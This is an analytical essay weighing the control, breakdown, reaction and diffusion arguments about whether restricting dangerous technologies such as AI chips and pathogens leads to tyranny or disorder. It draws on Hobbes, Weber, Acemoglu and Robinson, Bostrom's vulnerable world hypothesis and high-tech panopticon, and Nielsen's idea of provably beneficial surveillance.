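# Whether Restricting Dangerous Technologies Leads to Authoritarian Control or to Social Breakdown

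## The arguments and the terms they use

Some technologies allow a few people to do enormous harm to many others. Governments restrict plutonium, nerve agents and certain pathogens for this reason, and some researchers want them to restrict the most advanced AI too. Enforcing these restrictions usually requires surveillance. Some people expect that surveillance to end in authoritarian rule, while others expect it to fall short and to cause disorder by destroying the trust and legal remedies that keep most people peaceful.

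One proposal to restrict computer chips raises fears of both authoritarian control and social breakdown. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) wants states to gather all AI chips, the costly specialised processors that train and run large AI models, into a limited number of data centers and allow their use only under international supervision. He expects machines far smarter than people to kill everyone, and reasons that a ban with gaps would only delay this. Under his proposal, a state that built an unsupervised data center and ignored diplomatic efforts to stop it could face a conventional airstrike.

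Opponents object that such a ban would require a worldwide tyranny. Yudkowsky replies that states slowed the spread of nuclear weapons for decades, yet the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, does not control people's daily lives. A commenter on the essay had nearly the opposite worry, about states that suppress other grounds for trust, apply their rules by exception and leave people no recourse except self-defence.

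The control argument is that restricting dangerous technologies could lead to tyranny, and the breakdown argument is that it could lead to disorder. The reaction argument is that disorder leads publics and rulers to adopt authoritarian measures, which makes breakdown a route to tyranny rather than an alternative to it. The diffusion argument is that leaving a dangerous technology unrestricted itself weakens the state and causes disorder.

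### The control argument

Spelled out, the control argument runs as follows.

1. A few people could use the technology to kill or ruin very many.
2. One success is too many, so the state has to find the people who are trying before they succeed, and for that it has to watch everyone who might try.
3. Watching so many people, and acting in time on what the watchers find, takes secrecy, speed and power in few hands.
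4. The people who hold this power turn it to other uses, and nobody else is strong enough to take it back.
5. So the restriction ends in authoritarian rule.

Part of the first premise appears in *Leviathan* (1651), where Thomas Hobbes observed that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by secret plotting or by joining with others. A plotter at that time could kill a king but not the population of a whole city. The best-known modern version of the argument's opening steps is Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some invention could devastate civilisation unless the world gets much better at prevention.

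The closest support for the third premise comes from the Harvard scholar Elaine Scarry, whose views appear in Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014). Scarry calls nuclear arms "out-of-ratio" weapons because they give a very small number of people the power to annihilate very large numbers. A population cannot take part in authorising their use, and an incoming attack leaves no time for a legislature to vote on war. In Scarry's view, the choice was between getting rid of the weapons and getting rid of Congress and the citizens.

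Scarry's claim is about governments that own such weapons, while the control argument is about governments that keep them from others. A state can ban private possession of plutonium without giving any official the power to launch a nuclear weapon. Scarry's reasoning applies only where the restriction also depends on speed and secrecy, and even then governments may be able to avoid some of the damage. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* also concludes that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy, because nuclear war is too fast and destructive for adequate control. But it finds that states could avoid excessive executive power and secrecy if they made different assumptions about what deterrence requires.

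None of this addresses the fourth premise, that power granted for one purpose spreads to others and stays in place. That premise is a historical claim and can be settled only by examining historical cases.

### The breakdown argument

The breakdown argument has no standard text. Its steps come from people who were mostly writing about other things, and hardly any of them would accept the whole argument. Here, partial control means restriction that reaches only some of the people, places or countries able to use the technology. Recourse means a lawful way to settle a dispute or challenge a decision, such as a court, a vote or an appeal.

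1. Most people refrain from violence because they trust others, accept the authorities as entitled to rule, and have recourse.
2. Surveillance and selective enforcement weaken all three.
3. Partial control does not bring enough force to suppress the violence that trust, acceptance and recourse used to prevent.
4. People who have lost these things, and who have little to fear from the state, settle their disputes themselves, and some of those disputes turn violent.
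5. So partial control invites disorder.

Psychologists who study why people obey the law come closest to stating the first premise. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, say that regulation depends in significant part on citizens' willingness to consent and actively cooperate, which depends in turn on whether they feel obliged to obey and trust legal authorities. Tyler goes further in *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice* and calls deterrence a costly and minimally effective way to secure compliance.

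This research concerns compliance with the law across a population, and a person who wants to release a pathogen is very unlike the average citizen. More courteous policing will probably not deter such a person. The research is relevant indirectly, because it also concerns the public's cooperation with the authorities. Neighbours, colleagues and suppliers notice odd behaviour long before an agency does. If the state has lost legitimacy and they distrust the agency, they may not report what they notice, which makes the few dangerous people harder to find.

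On the second premise, Tyler and Mentovich write that regulating behaviour through threats *can* undermine people's own commitment to norms, rules and authorities, but the argument holds only if it usually does. Tyler and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing*, add that after decades of relying on sanctions, legal authorities had still not dealt with public distrust of the police, the courts and the law. That is evidence that punishment fails to create trust, which is weaker than evidence that it destroys trust. Dirk Helbing, who studies complex social systems at ETH Zürich, thinks that societies built on surveillance and punishment cannot last. His 2013 article, *Qualified trust, not surveillance, is the basis of a stable society*, is an opinion piece with no measurements of trust or violence.

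Selective enforcement does damage differently, by making punishment hard to predict. Yudkowsky, who opposes the breakdown argument, says that lawful force is tolerable because people can predict and avoid it. For example, nobody shoots people who pay their taxes. Once officials choose whom to punish among many who broke the same rule, staying on good terms with them matters more than following the rule, and appealing to the rule doesn't help. Partial control makes such choices hard to avoid because officials cannot reach everyone.

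The third premise comes from Hobbes, who argues that where there is no common power, or one "not great enough for our security", every man will rely on his own strength and may lawfully do so. A sovereign too weak to provide security therefore leaves people roughly where they would be with none.

The breakdown argument relies on both Hobbes and the psychologists Tyler and Mentovich, even though they disagree with Hobbes about what keeps the peace. Tyler and Mentovich put great weight on consent. Hobbes thought that promises "without the Sword, are but Words", and that people follow partiality, pride and revenge unless they fear some power. The argument works only if both views are partly right. If consent keeps the peace at low levels of surveillance and fear keeps it at very high levels, there may be a range in between where the state has lost people's consent but cannot yet make them fear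 it enough to keep the peace, and partial control would fall in that range.

Whether the stretch exists depends on how fast trust falls as force rises. Let *n* be the number of dangerous attempts people make, and let *c* be coverage, the share of those attempts that a system of control would stop. The number that succeed is *n*(1 − *c*). If the system angers people and attempts rise from *n*₀ to *n*₁, it makes matters worse only if *n*₁(1 − *c*) is greater than *n*₀, which requires attempts to grow by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *c*). They would have to more than double at 50% coverage and grow more than tenfold at 90%. The breakdown argument is therefore plausible for systems with low coverage and rather implausible for those with high coverage.

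The argument's defenders reply that the formula counts only the attempts that the system exists to stop. If people stop trusting the courts and begin to settle debts with knives, a registry of AI chips will not prevent any of the extra stabbings. The argument may therefore be stronger when it predicts ordinary violence than when it predicts that more people will turn to the restricted technology.

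The fourth premise has a gap. Yudkowsky's commenter expects people without recourse to defend themselves, alone or together, but they can also submit, emigrate, or quietly break the rule and hope not to be caught. Helbing similarly describes controlled people as growing afraid to make decisions, censoring themselves, and innovating less. Such a society is dreary and perhaps declining, but it does not sound violent.

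### The reaction argument

The reaction argument begins where the breakdown argument ends.

1. Disorder makes people afraid for their lives and property.
2. Frightened people hand power to whoever promises protection, and rulers who want more power find it easy to take.
3. They do not give it back when order returns.
4. So disorder leads to authoritarian rule.

Hobbes recommended the second step as the way out of war. People would confer all their power and strength on one man, or on one assembly, and treat whatever that ruler did for their common peace as their own act. People who make the reaction argument accept roughly the same description but dread the result. Because the ruler could be an assembly, even this most famous account of the bargain leaves open whether it produces a dictator.

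Helbing more recently made a similar observation, that democracies have cut back freedoms step by step since September 11, 2001, with each terrorist threat giving them new reasons to extend the security apparatus. If so, the process works like a ratchet. It still falls short of tyranny, because a country can collect too much information on its citizens and still vote its governments out.

If the reaction argument is right, the first two camps disagree less than they seem to, because control leads to tyranny either directly or through disorder. If the diffusion argument is also right, doing nothing leads to tyranny too. Anyone who accepts all four arguments has no safe option and has to ask which course is least likely to end in tyranny.

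### Theories of how states keep order

Several older theories run underneath these arguments, and they give different answers to the question of what a restriction does to a state.

Hobbes argues that without a common power there is no law, and that without law nothing is unjust. A sovereign makes justice possible by making it safe for people to keep their word. A small alliance cannot provide that safety, because a few more people on the other side are enough to defeat it, and a large crowd cannot provide it unless a single judgement directs it. The theory strongly supports restricting dangerous technologies, since anything that lets small groups threaten the sovereign threatens everyone's safety, but it offers very little to someone the sovereign wrongs.

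The German sociologist Max Weber (1919), in *Politics as a Vocation*, defined the state by its means, as a group of people that successfully claims to be the only rightful user of force in its territory. Others may use force only as far as the state permits. This monopoly on violence requires that people regard the state as the sole source of the right to use force, but not that the state stop every murder. The monopoly can therefore fail either because the state has too little force or because too few people accept its claim.

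Weber found three grounds for the belief that authority is legitimate: tradition, devotion to an extraordinary leader, and confidence in the validity of rules. Selective enforcement weakens confidence in the rules. People who have lost that confidence might turn to a leader instead, which gives the reaction argument a mechanism that Hobbes's version lacks.

In *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (2022), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson model order as the outcome of a race between an elite and the rest of society. The elite builds up state capacity, such as the ability to tax, while the rest of society builds up its capacity to organise and resist. These capacities affect each side's chance of winning a contest, and the winner sets policy. Once a side's capacity passes a threshold, adding more becomes easier. Britain's excise tax, for example, needed trained,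 paid and supervised officers all over the country before it worked, and was easier to extend afterwards. Small differences at the start can therefore grow into large ones.

The race has three possible end points. If the elite starts well ahead, the state becomes despotic, as in Prussia. If society starts well ahead, hardly any state develops, as in Montenegro. If they start close together, both grow stronger in response to each other, as in Switzerland. Acemoglu and Robinson use "narrow corridor" for the range in which state and society are both strong enough to check each other. In Prospect's interview *James Robinson*, Robinson places China on the despotic side of the corridor, and Yemen and Lebanon on the side where society dominates the state.

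On this model, restricting dangerous technologies should not be expected to lead to the same outcome everywhere, because the same change can have opposite effects. A new power of inspection might move a weak state into the corridor and a balanced one out of it. Acemoglu and Robinson predict that, of two countries with equally capable societies, the one with the stronger state is likelier to turn despotic after the same shock. The model also gives a reason to doubt the breakdown argument. Society's capacity to organise depends partly on trust, so if surveillance destroys trust, it weakens society relative to the state, which on this model leads to despotism. A country where state and society are both weak is not one of the model's three end points. This does not refute the breakdown argument, because the three histories illustrate the model more than they test it.

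Economic privilege, like trust and force, can keep people from fighting. According to *Violence and Social Orders* (North, Wallis and Weingast, 2009), rulers in most societies limit violence by manipulating the economy so that powerful people hold privileges, such as lucrative monopolies, that they could lose if fighting starts. North and colleagues call these societies natural states, and count only about 25 countries that have moved on to open access, in which anyone may form a political or economic organisation and compete.

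A licence to use a restricted technology is much like this kind of privilege. Partial control might therefore keep the peace by giving licences to the people most able to break it, a possibility that the third premise of the breakdown argument leaves out. According to North and colleagues, this kind of arrangement slows economic and political development. It also restrains only the people who receive privileges, and if a technology makes others dangerous too, there may not be enough privileges for everyone who could break the peace.

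In *Bounding Power*, the American political scientist Daniel Deudney (2007) explains both fears with one theory, in which insecurity comes from the absence of restraint on violent power. Under anarchy, nothing stops people from attacking each other, and under despotism, nothing stops the government, which can be as severe a threat to its subjects as anarchy is. Security requires avoiding both. Deudney adds that technology keeps enlarging the area over which this holds, since people can now do great violence to each other across a continent or an ocean.

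Deudney's middle way is "negarchy", an order in which the parts restrain one another and none rules the others. The main historical example, in Deudney (1995), *The Philadelphian system*, is the American Union from 1787 to 1861, though a sceptic could object that it ended in civil war. A reviewer for the Carnegie Council asked how the world could reach such a government without too much of the violence or hierarchy that the theory is meant to avoid.

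### Partial or complete, people or facilities, temporary or permanent

Arguments about restriction often go wrong because the two sides have different restrictions in mind. It helps to ask three things about any proposal.

The difference between partial and complete control matters more when a single misuse would be catastrophic. A system that stops 99% of the attempts to misuse an ordinary weapon prevents about 99% of the deaths. With a technology that could cause a catastrophe in one use, the danger is that at least one attempt gets through. If attempts are independent and the system stops each with probability *c*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − *cⁿ*. When the system stops 99% of attempts, that chance is about 10% for ten attempts and about 63% for a hundred.

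American planners met this problem in 1946, when the United States considered handing its atomic bombs and materials to an international agency. Craig recounts in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while the Americans still held their arsenal, and that the Americans feared giving up the bomb only to discover that the Soviets had secretly built one. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a 99% guarantee against cheating was not good enough. Neither side would disarm on those terms, and Craig concludes that only a world state with a monopoly on war-making weapons could reliably solve the problem. Deudney rejects such a state on a global version of the control argument, that there might be no escaping it if it turned tyrannical.

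The later inspections were partial and did not disarm the great powers, but they seem to have helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, which is the precedent Yudkowsky relies on. Partial control can therefore be useful for one purpose even when it fails at another.

A restriction can be enforced by watching people or by watching facilities. Helbing was concerned with watching people, and wrote of up to 1,500 variables recorded about each of some half a billion people. The chip proposal would watch facilities that are large, expensive and few. Yudkowsky remarks that a ban on spending billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal data center would add very little to what most people are already forbidden to do. The control argument's second premise, that the state has to watch everyone who might try, is false of a technology that needs a visible factory, but it becomes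 true if a laptop is enough. Watching facilities also involves watching some people, because a government that guards a building will want to know who works in it.

*Is the result temporary or permanent?* Control can be temporary, like a curfew that lapses after a month, or lasting, like a secret police. It is hard to set an end date for controls on dangerous technologies because nobody can disinvent them. Hobbes thought an authority set up for one battle or one war was useless, because people fall out again once the common enemy has gone. But Acemoglu told MIT News that the longer a despotic state exists, "the more self-reinforcing it becomes", as its hierarchy hardens and society weakens. Disorder can also be temporary or permanent. Two years of killings and a failed state both count as breakdown, but only the failed state resembles what Hobbes feared.

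### What would count against each argument

The control argument would be seriously weakened if a restriction had lasted for decades, with high coverage, in countries where courts still ruled against the government and voters still removed governments from office. If that restriction applied to facilities, it would refute only the broad version of the argument, not the claim that watching *people* leads to tyranny. Dictatorships that also restrict technologies are weak evidence for the argument unless the restriction came first and the dictators built their rule on it.

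The best evidence on the breakdown argument would come from a natural experiment, in which a real event brought a restriction to some places and not to others. If killings did not rise in places under partial control compared with similar places without it, that would count against the argument. So would a society that stayed peaceful despite heavy surveillance, little trust, little recourse and police who missed a great deal. A rise in killings would not be enough to confirm the argument. Banning a product that people want creates an illegal trade, and if traders shot each other over the profits while everybody else trusted the courts as much as before, the argument would be wrong about why killings rose.

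The reaction argument predicts that disorder comes first and that a frightened public then accepts authoritarian rule, so testing it requires knowing the order of events. Every country that went through severe disorder and kept its elections and courts is evidence against the argument, as is every grant of emergency powers that expired on schedule. Cases where the would-be rulers organised the disorder themselves also count against it, because the violence was then part of a seizure of power that had begun before the public reacted.

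## Bostrom's proposal for worldwide preventive surveillance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the fullest case for watching everyone in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, because a technology cannot be uninvented. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom believes luck, rather than careful policy, explains why nobody has drawn one yet.

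Bostrom illustrates a black ball by changing one fact of physics. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. A government that learned of this might first ban nuclear physics, but the physicists it dismissed would speculate about the reason, and some would guess right. After the first few cities were destroyed, the government would confiscate glass, batteries and magnets. Police would raid homes, pay informers and perhaps execute people on the spot for keeping forbidden materials. Nihilists, extortionists and curious people would still destroy many cities.

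That is the optimistic version of "easy nukes". In the pessimistic version, law and order break down entirely and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons. In this thought experiment, the technology itself causes both of the outcomes that people fear from restriction, authoritarian control and social breakdown.

Bostrom hypothesises that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features.

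1. Preventive policing is limited. No state can watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
2. Global governance is limited. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

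This is a demanding standard. Murders happen in the best-run countries, so every country on earth is semi-anarchic in this sense.

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, explains why the question is hard to settle. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire and would find the idea absurd, but once they learned enough chemistry, any of them could start one that consumed everything in its path. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows how a civilisation could be vulnerable for a long time without suspecting it. He calls the roughly opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis,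 and complains that many technology enthusiasts assume it without argument.

### Which dangers surveillance would address

Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types.

- Easy nukes (Type 1): a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want mass destruction can bring it about.
- Safe first strike (Type 2a): powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it, for instance because whoever attacks first survives.
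- Worse global warming (Type 2b): a great many people each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
- Surprising strangelets (Type 0): a technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning people set off the disaster by accident. The name comes from an imagined physics experiment that turns the planet into strange matter.

Surveillance of individuals is central only in the easy-nukes case. In the warming case, governments can punish polluters after the fact, and missing a few does little harm. In the first-strike case, the dangerous actors are the governments. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control could well make this case worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

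Even some technologies of the easy-nukes type would leave time for narrower measures. A new biological weapon might at first require specialist skills and a particular kind of laboratory, so careful screening of laboratory staff could keep it away from destructive people for a few years. Bostrom also suggests that a small number of closely monitored firms could make DNA to order, so that customers would not need their own synthesis machines. The case for monitoring everybody, rather than just facilities and the people in them, begins once the ingredients are available everywhere and the knowledge has spread. Deterrence would also fail by then, since some attackers would go ahead even if they were certain to be caught.

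### The high-tech panopticon

For that situation, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions.

1. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio.
2. AI software classifies the wearer's activities from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.
3. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
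4. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.
5. A wearer who ignores repeated warnings may face arrest or some other penalty.

People may take the tag off only in places with other sensors, including most rooms and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Other software and people monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom deliberately chose Orwellian names as a reminder that a government might use the system for other purposes.

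Bostrom calculates that the world could monitor everyone for less than 1% of its GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. That figure is an assumption about future prices, not an estimate of today's cost. He thinks the system might save money, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

False alarms could be a bigger obstacle than hardware. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly flagged each wearer once a year. With eight billion wearers, the officers would have to review about 22 million innocent recordings every day. Bostrom suggests sending each suspicious recording, with identities removed, to 100 random citizens and passing it to the authorities if at least ten of them think it deserves a closer look. Screening the false alarms this way would require 2.2 billion viewings a day.

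The panopticon might arrive gradually, as people accept one convenient device after another, or suddenly, after a frightening event. Bostrom expects that after a few major cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He also thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to destroy a city and could not be deterred. Applied to the whole world, those two figures give at least 8,000 plotters and 800,000 innocent prisoners. This is an extreme form of the reaction argument, because the frightened public would demand the repression.

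Bostrom mentions milder versions, in which only people on a watch list wear tags, or people under weak suspicion only lose access to dangerous materials. These would spare most of the population, but nearly everyone on such a list would be innocent and would have little reason to keep trusting the authorities who put them on it.

States would also come under pressure. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, Bostrom thinks it would be unacceptable for even one country to lack this system of control, including a country whose constitution protects privacy. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Under his hypothesis, one dominant superpower could impose the system on everyone else, and he does not require that it use only legitimate means. People who think order rests mainly on consent would expect an imposed system to cause trouble.

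### Bostrom's own warnings

Bostrom offers all this as one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and does not judge whether it outweighs the reasons against them, several of which he names. Despotic governments could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life, and people who believed that everything they did was recorded might become bland and guarded. If a pernicious ideology took hold in a world government, it might be permanent, because the government could forbid the experiments that would show people something better.

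Bostrom argues that it could be too late to start building the surveillance system after the discovery of a "black ball", a technology that would by default devastate civilization. A reliable system would take many years to build, while the warning might last only hours or days. For example, a blogger could explain how to misuse a discovery that a laboratory published a week earlier. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, but concedes that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to use it.

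Bostrom offers two answers to that risk. First, the system could be designed so that several independent parties must give permission before it operates, and each official sees only the information that a decision requires. Second, a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a crisis. If the reaction argument is right that frightened publics accept almost anything, that is a reason to have a decent system ready before a crisis.

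A weakness of this second answer is that the calm government that builds the system may not be in office when the panic comes. A frightened successor would inherit a finished surveillance network and need only remove the safeguards, which is much quicker than building a network from nothing. Bostrom concedes that a well-intentioned project could also go wrong in other ways, such as by inspiring imitators who leave out the democratic safeguards.

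### How a pause on AI could go wrong

Bostrom has since applied similar worries to AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to arrive. His starting point is that about 170,000 people die every day and that such an AI might cure ageing. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if it arrives safely. Launching it immediately therefore raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds about 97%. In more elaborate models, the best choice is often to pause for months or a few years just before full deployment.

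Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In the paper's online discussion, a critic objected that its calculations assume away almost all the moral and practical problems. A commenter who appears to be Bostrom conceded in reply that, all things considered, he would not endorse considering only the interests of existing people. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire does not depend on the calculations or on that stance, so a reader can accept the list and still reject the 97% figure.

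Several items on the list match the arguments about restriction in general. States might build a strong control apparatus to enforce the pause, and the world might become more totalitarian. The pause might cause a recession that leads people to see life as a fight over limited resources and turn on one another. The campaign for a pause might push some people into extremism or violence. Developers might carry on in secret or move to less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security might shift the work to the military, which would reduce democratic oversight and raise the risk of AI-assisted coups. Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

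The risks also depend on who does the pausing. A company ahead of its rivals can slow down on its own without enforcement, but only until somebody catches up, and Bostrom notes that the leaders are now a few months ahead at most. A government moratorium can last longer but brings more danger of militarisation and of leaders using the new powers to entrench themselves. An international ban with good verification might avoid some of that. However, tight enforcement might lead towards a global totalitarian system, while loose enforcement would let AI development continue among cheats and in the least cooperative states. Bostrom sees more promise in short agreed pauses, with inspectors checking that the biggest AI data centers stand idle.

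A pause could become permanent through ordinary caution alone, because each time it was due to end, the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but a single international body with broad discretion would have no competitors. This differs from the usual control argument, which assumes that rulers cling to power because they want it.

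### How much coverage is enough

The problem with loose enforcement is its low coverage. If one million people were able to cause a catastrophe and one in 100,000 of them tried each year, there would be 10 attempts a year. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of any real threat.

| Coverage | Expected catastrophes per year | Chance of at least one in 50 years | Attempts per year above which the system does net harm |
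|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | almost 100% | 20 |
| 90% | 1 | almost 100% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 39% | 10,000 |

If there are about ten attempts a year, a system that stops nine in ten allows about one catastrophe a year. Stopping 99.9% of them would still leave a 39% chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years. To reduce that chance to 1%, the system could miss only about one attempt in 50,000.

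The last column multiplies the 10 attempts by the break-even factor, 1/(1 − coverage). At 99.9% coverage, resentment of the system would have to drive one capable person in a hundred to attempt a catastrophe every year, which is hard to believe. At 50%, just over ten more attackers among the million would be enough, so the breakdown argument is strongest where coverage is low.

It is not negligible at 90% either. A tenfold rise here means only about 90 extra attackers among a million people. Bostrom lists revenge for perceived injustices among the motives for destroying a city, and jailing someone on a 1% suspicion would give them that motive. The same grievance seems less likely to make anyone release a pathogen that would kill their own family as well as the police.

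Missing countries can matter more than how well the surveillance works. Suppose the tags stop 99.9% of attempts wherever people wear them, but 40% of the capable people live in countries that refused to join. Those people still make four attempts a year with nobody to stop them, so the system stops only about 60% of attempts worldwide. Attackers could also move to those countries. This is why Bostrom wants global governance as well as policing, and why his argument weighs so heavily against letting countries opt out.

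In the example, every successful attack is a catastrophe for the world, but this is true of only some weapons, so the same system could be good enough for one technology and useless for another. If a system stopped 99.9% of the 8,000 potential city-destroyers, about eight cities would be lost, which would be appalling but well short of what Bostrom means by the devastation of civilisation. If each of the 8,000 instead had a pathogen that could kill billions, even one successful attack would be too many.

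Nobody knows in advance whether it would take one successful attacker or hundreds to devastate civilisation with a new technology. Because of this uncertainty, Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives would reduce the risk from easy-nukes technologies by only 5% or 10%. If that is right, doubling the number should raise the risk by a similarly small amount, which weakens the breakdown argument. It also weakens the case for mediocre surveillance, since stopping half of all attempts does no more good than halving the number of people who make them. On this estimate, surveillance with low coverage would neither raise nor lower the largest risks by much, so its ordinary harms, such as wrongful arrests and lost trust, count for more in the decision.

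### Whether leaving the technology alone would be worse

The diffusion argument is the main reply to people who would rather not restrict anything. A state keeps order partly because it can arrest people, but it can hardly arrest, tax, or enforce a court judgment against someone who will destroy the city in response. As more people acquire the power to do this, the state loses its monopoly on violence, and everyone else loses the protection that gave them a reason to obey. Civil liberties would not survive this for long, because nobody would be left to uphold them.

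But the argument applies to a surveillance state too, because people who can destroy a city can also refuse to wear a tag. The government would therefore have to finish the panopticon before the weapon became available, when the public had seen no evidence that it was needed. Bostrom admits that, without such evidence, the will to act may never materialise.

The diffusion argument also assumes that defence cannot keep up with attack. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment might remove a biological threat without surveillance. Bostrom agrees that protective technology can end a period of vulnerability, and he wants governments to speed up its development relative to that of dangerous technology. However, inventing a defence is not enough, because a pathogen may need to be released only once, and a vaccine has to reach billions of people.

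History partly supports the argument. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. As far as is known, no group other than a state has ever had a nuclear weapon. Some people clearly have the motive, but nuclear weapons have so far been too hard for them to get.

### Whether a surveillance state would cause the catastrophe

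Some critics accept that black balls may exist but still think that a worldwide surveillance state would raise the risk. They argue that such a state would have to stay in power for centuries to suppress dangerous technology, so it would tend to treat opponents as threats to humanity. It would also have reason to suppress harmless inventions that might enrich its rivals, and to develop destructive weapons that nobody else was allowed to have. Bostrom suggests that a global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal in case anyone broke the rules, and ambitious factions would want to control that institution. Governments have also killed far more people, through massacre and famine, than any terrorist group has.

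In a footnote, Bostrom considers the even darker possibility that an AI police force and robot workers could remove rulers' practical reasons not to kill a large part of their population. Today, doing so would usually provoke revolts and wreck the economy. He replies that these technologies would also remove much of the motive, because rulers whom nobody could overthrow would not need to kill to stay in power, and a rich automated economy could support everyone at little cost to them. This is reassuring about rulers who want only power and money, but it would not restrain those who kill out of hatred or doctrine.

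A better defence of the proposal is that it is narrower than the critics assume. The hypothesis supports only the capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and preventing mass murder does not require anyone to police opinions. But the system might not stay that narrow. Once the cameras are running, looking for tax evaders and protesters as well would take little extra effort. Bostrom's suggestion that the panopticon could pay for itself relies on the police using it against ordinary crime, so it already involves what the control argument's fourth premise describes, that power granted for one purpose spreads to others.

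### Trust and single points of failure

Bostrom thinks surveillance could increase trust. If it made crime rare, people could deal with strangers more freely and might take up valuable practices that suspicion now discourages. His critics expect it to cause paranoia and take away the private space where people try out unpopular ideas.

The two sides partly mean different things by trust. One kind is confidence that other people cannot get away with hurting you, and the tags would provide plenty of that. The other is the belief that they would not hurt you even if they could get away with it. People mostly learn this second kind by taking small chances on each other, so a generation that had never needed to do so might have little of it to rely on if the system broke down. East Germany's network of informers offers some evidence on which effect would dominate.

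Relying on one system is itself dangerous. People who believed that the panopticon worked might neglect vaccines, emergency plans and laboratory safety, and would then suffer more from an attack that got through. Several weaker defences may be safer than one strong one. For example, if controls on materials, checks on laboratory staff, and tips from colleagues and neighbours each independently stopped 90% of attempts, only one attempt in a thousand would get past all three. In practice they would not be fully independent, because a clever attacker who evades one is more likely than average to evade the others.

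Surveillance could also do harm without making anyone more violent, because tips depend on people's willingness to talk to the authorities. If resentment cut the share of attempts that tips would stop from 90% to 50%, five times as many attackers would get through all three defences. A new surveillance system would have to stop at least four in five of those attackers to make up the loss.

### Tyranny and collapse together

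A country could suffer tyranny and collapse at once, though people often discuss them as alternatives. In the optimistic version of easy nukes, the police execute people for owning banned materials while residents flee cities that the police have failed to protect. The state can terrorise the people it catches, but it cannot catch most of those it is looking for. Each new attack gives it a reason to be harsher, but being harsher does not help it find attackers.

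Authoritarian control and social breakdown could also occur in different places. A government short of officers would probably guard the capital and its own monitoring stations first and leave the provinces to protect themselves. A demand for universal inspection might push one country out of Acemoglu and Robinson's narrow corridor into despotism, and a weaker one might collapse trying to comply.

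This possibility complicates the reaction argument, in which disorder comes first and tyranny follows as the cure. If the two come together, the harsh measures may never restore order, and the public may never get the safety it gave up its freedom for. It is unclear how long a country could stay in that condition. In the pessimistic version of the easy nukes scenario, the fighting might end only when society had become too poor to build bombs.

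### Surveillance with guarantees

Nielsen agrees that the world may be vulnerable but is extremely reluctant to accept the panopticon. He asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", a system that detects and suppresses catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as people have now, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to pursue most science. By "provably" he means mathematical proofs where they are available and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He thinks a proof of the whole system is impossible for anything in the real world.

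Nielsen is optimistic because technology companies seem to have done individuals relatively little harm with what they know. This puzzles him, since Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most of its targets. He also notes that past surveillance agencies had little outside oversight, rarely shared the work among bodies with different motives, and often faced no effective competition. He finds this encouraging because it suggests that designers of surveillance systems have hardly tried the obvious remedies.

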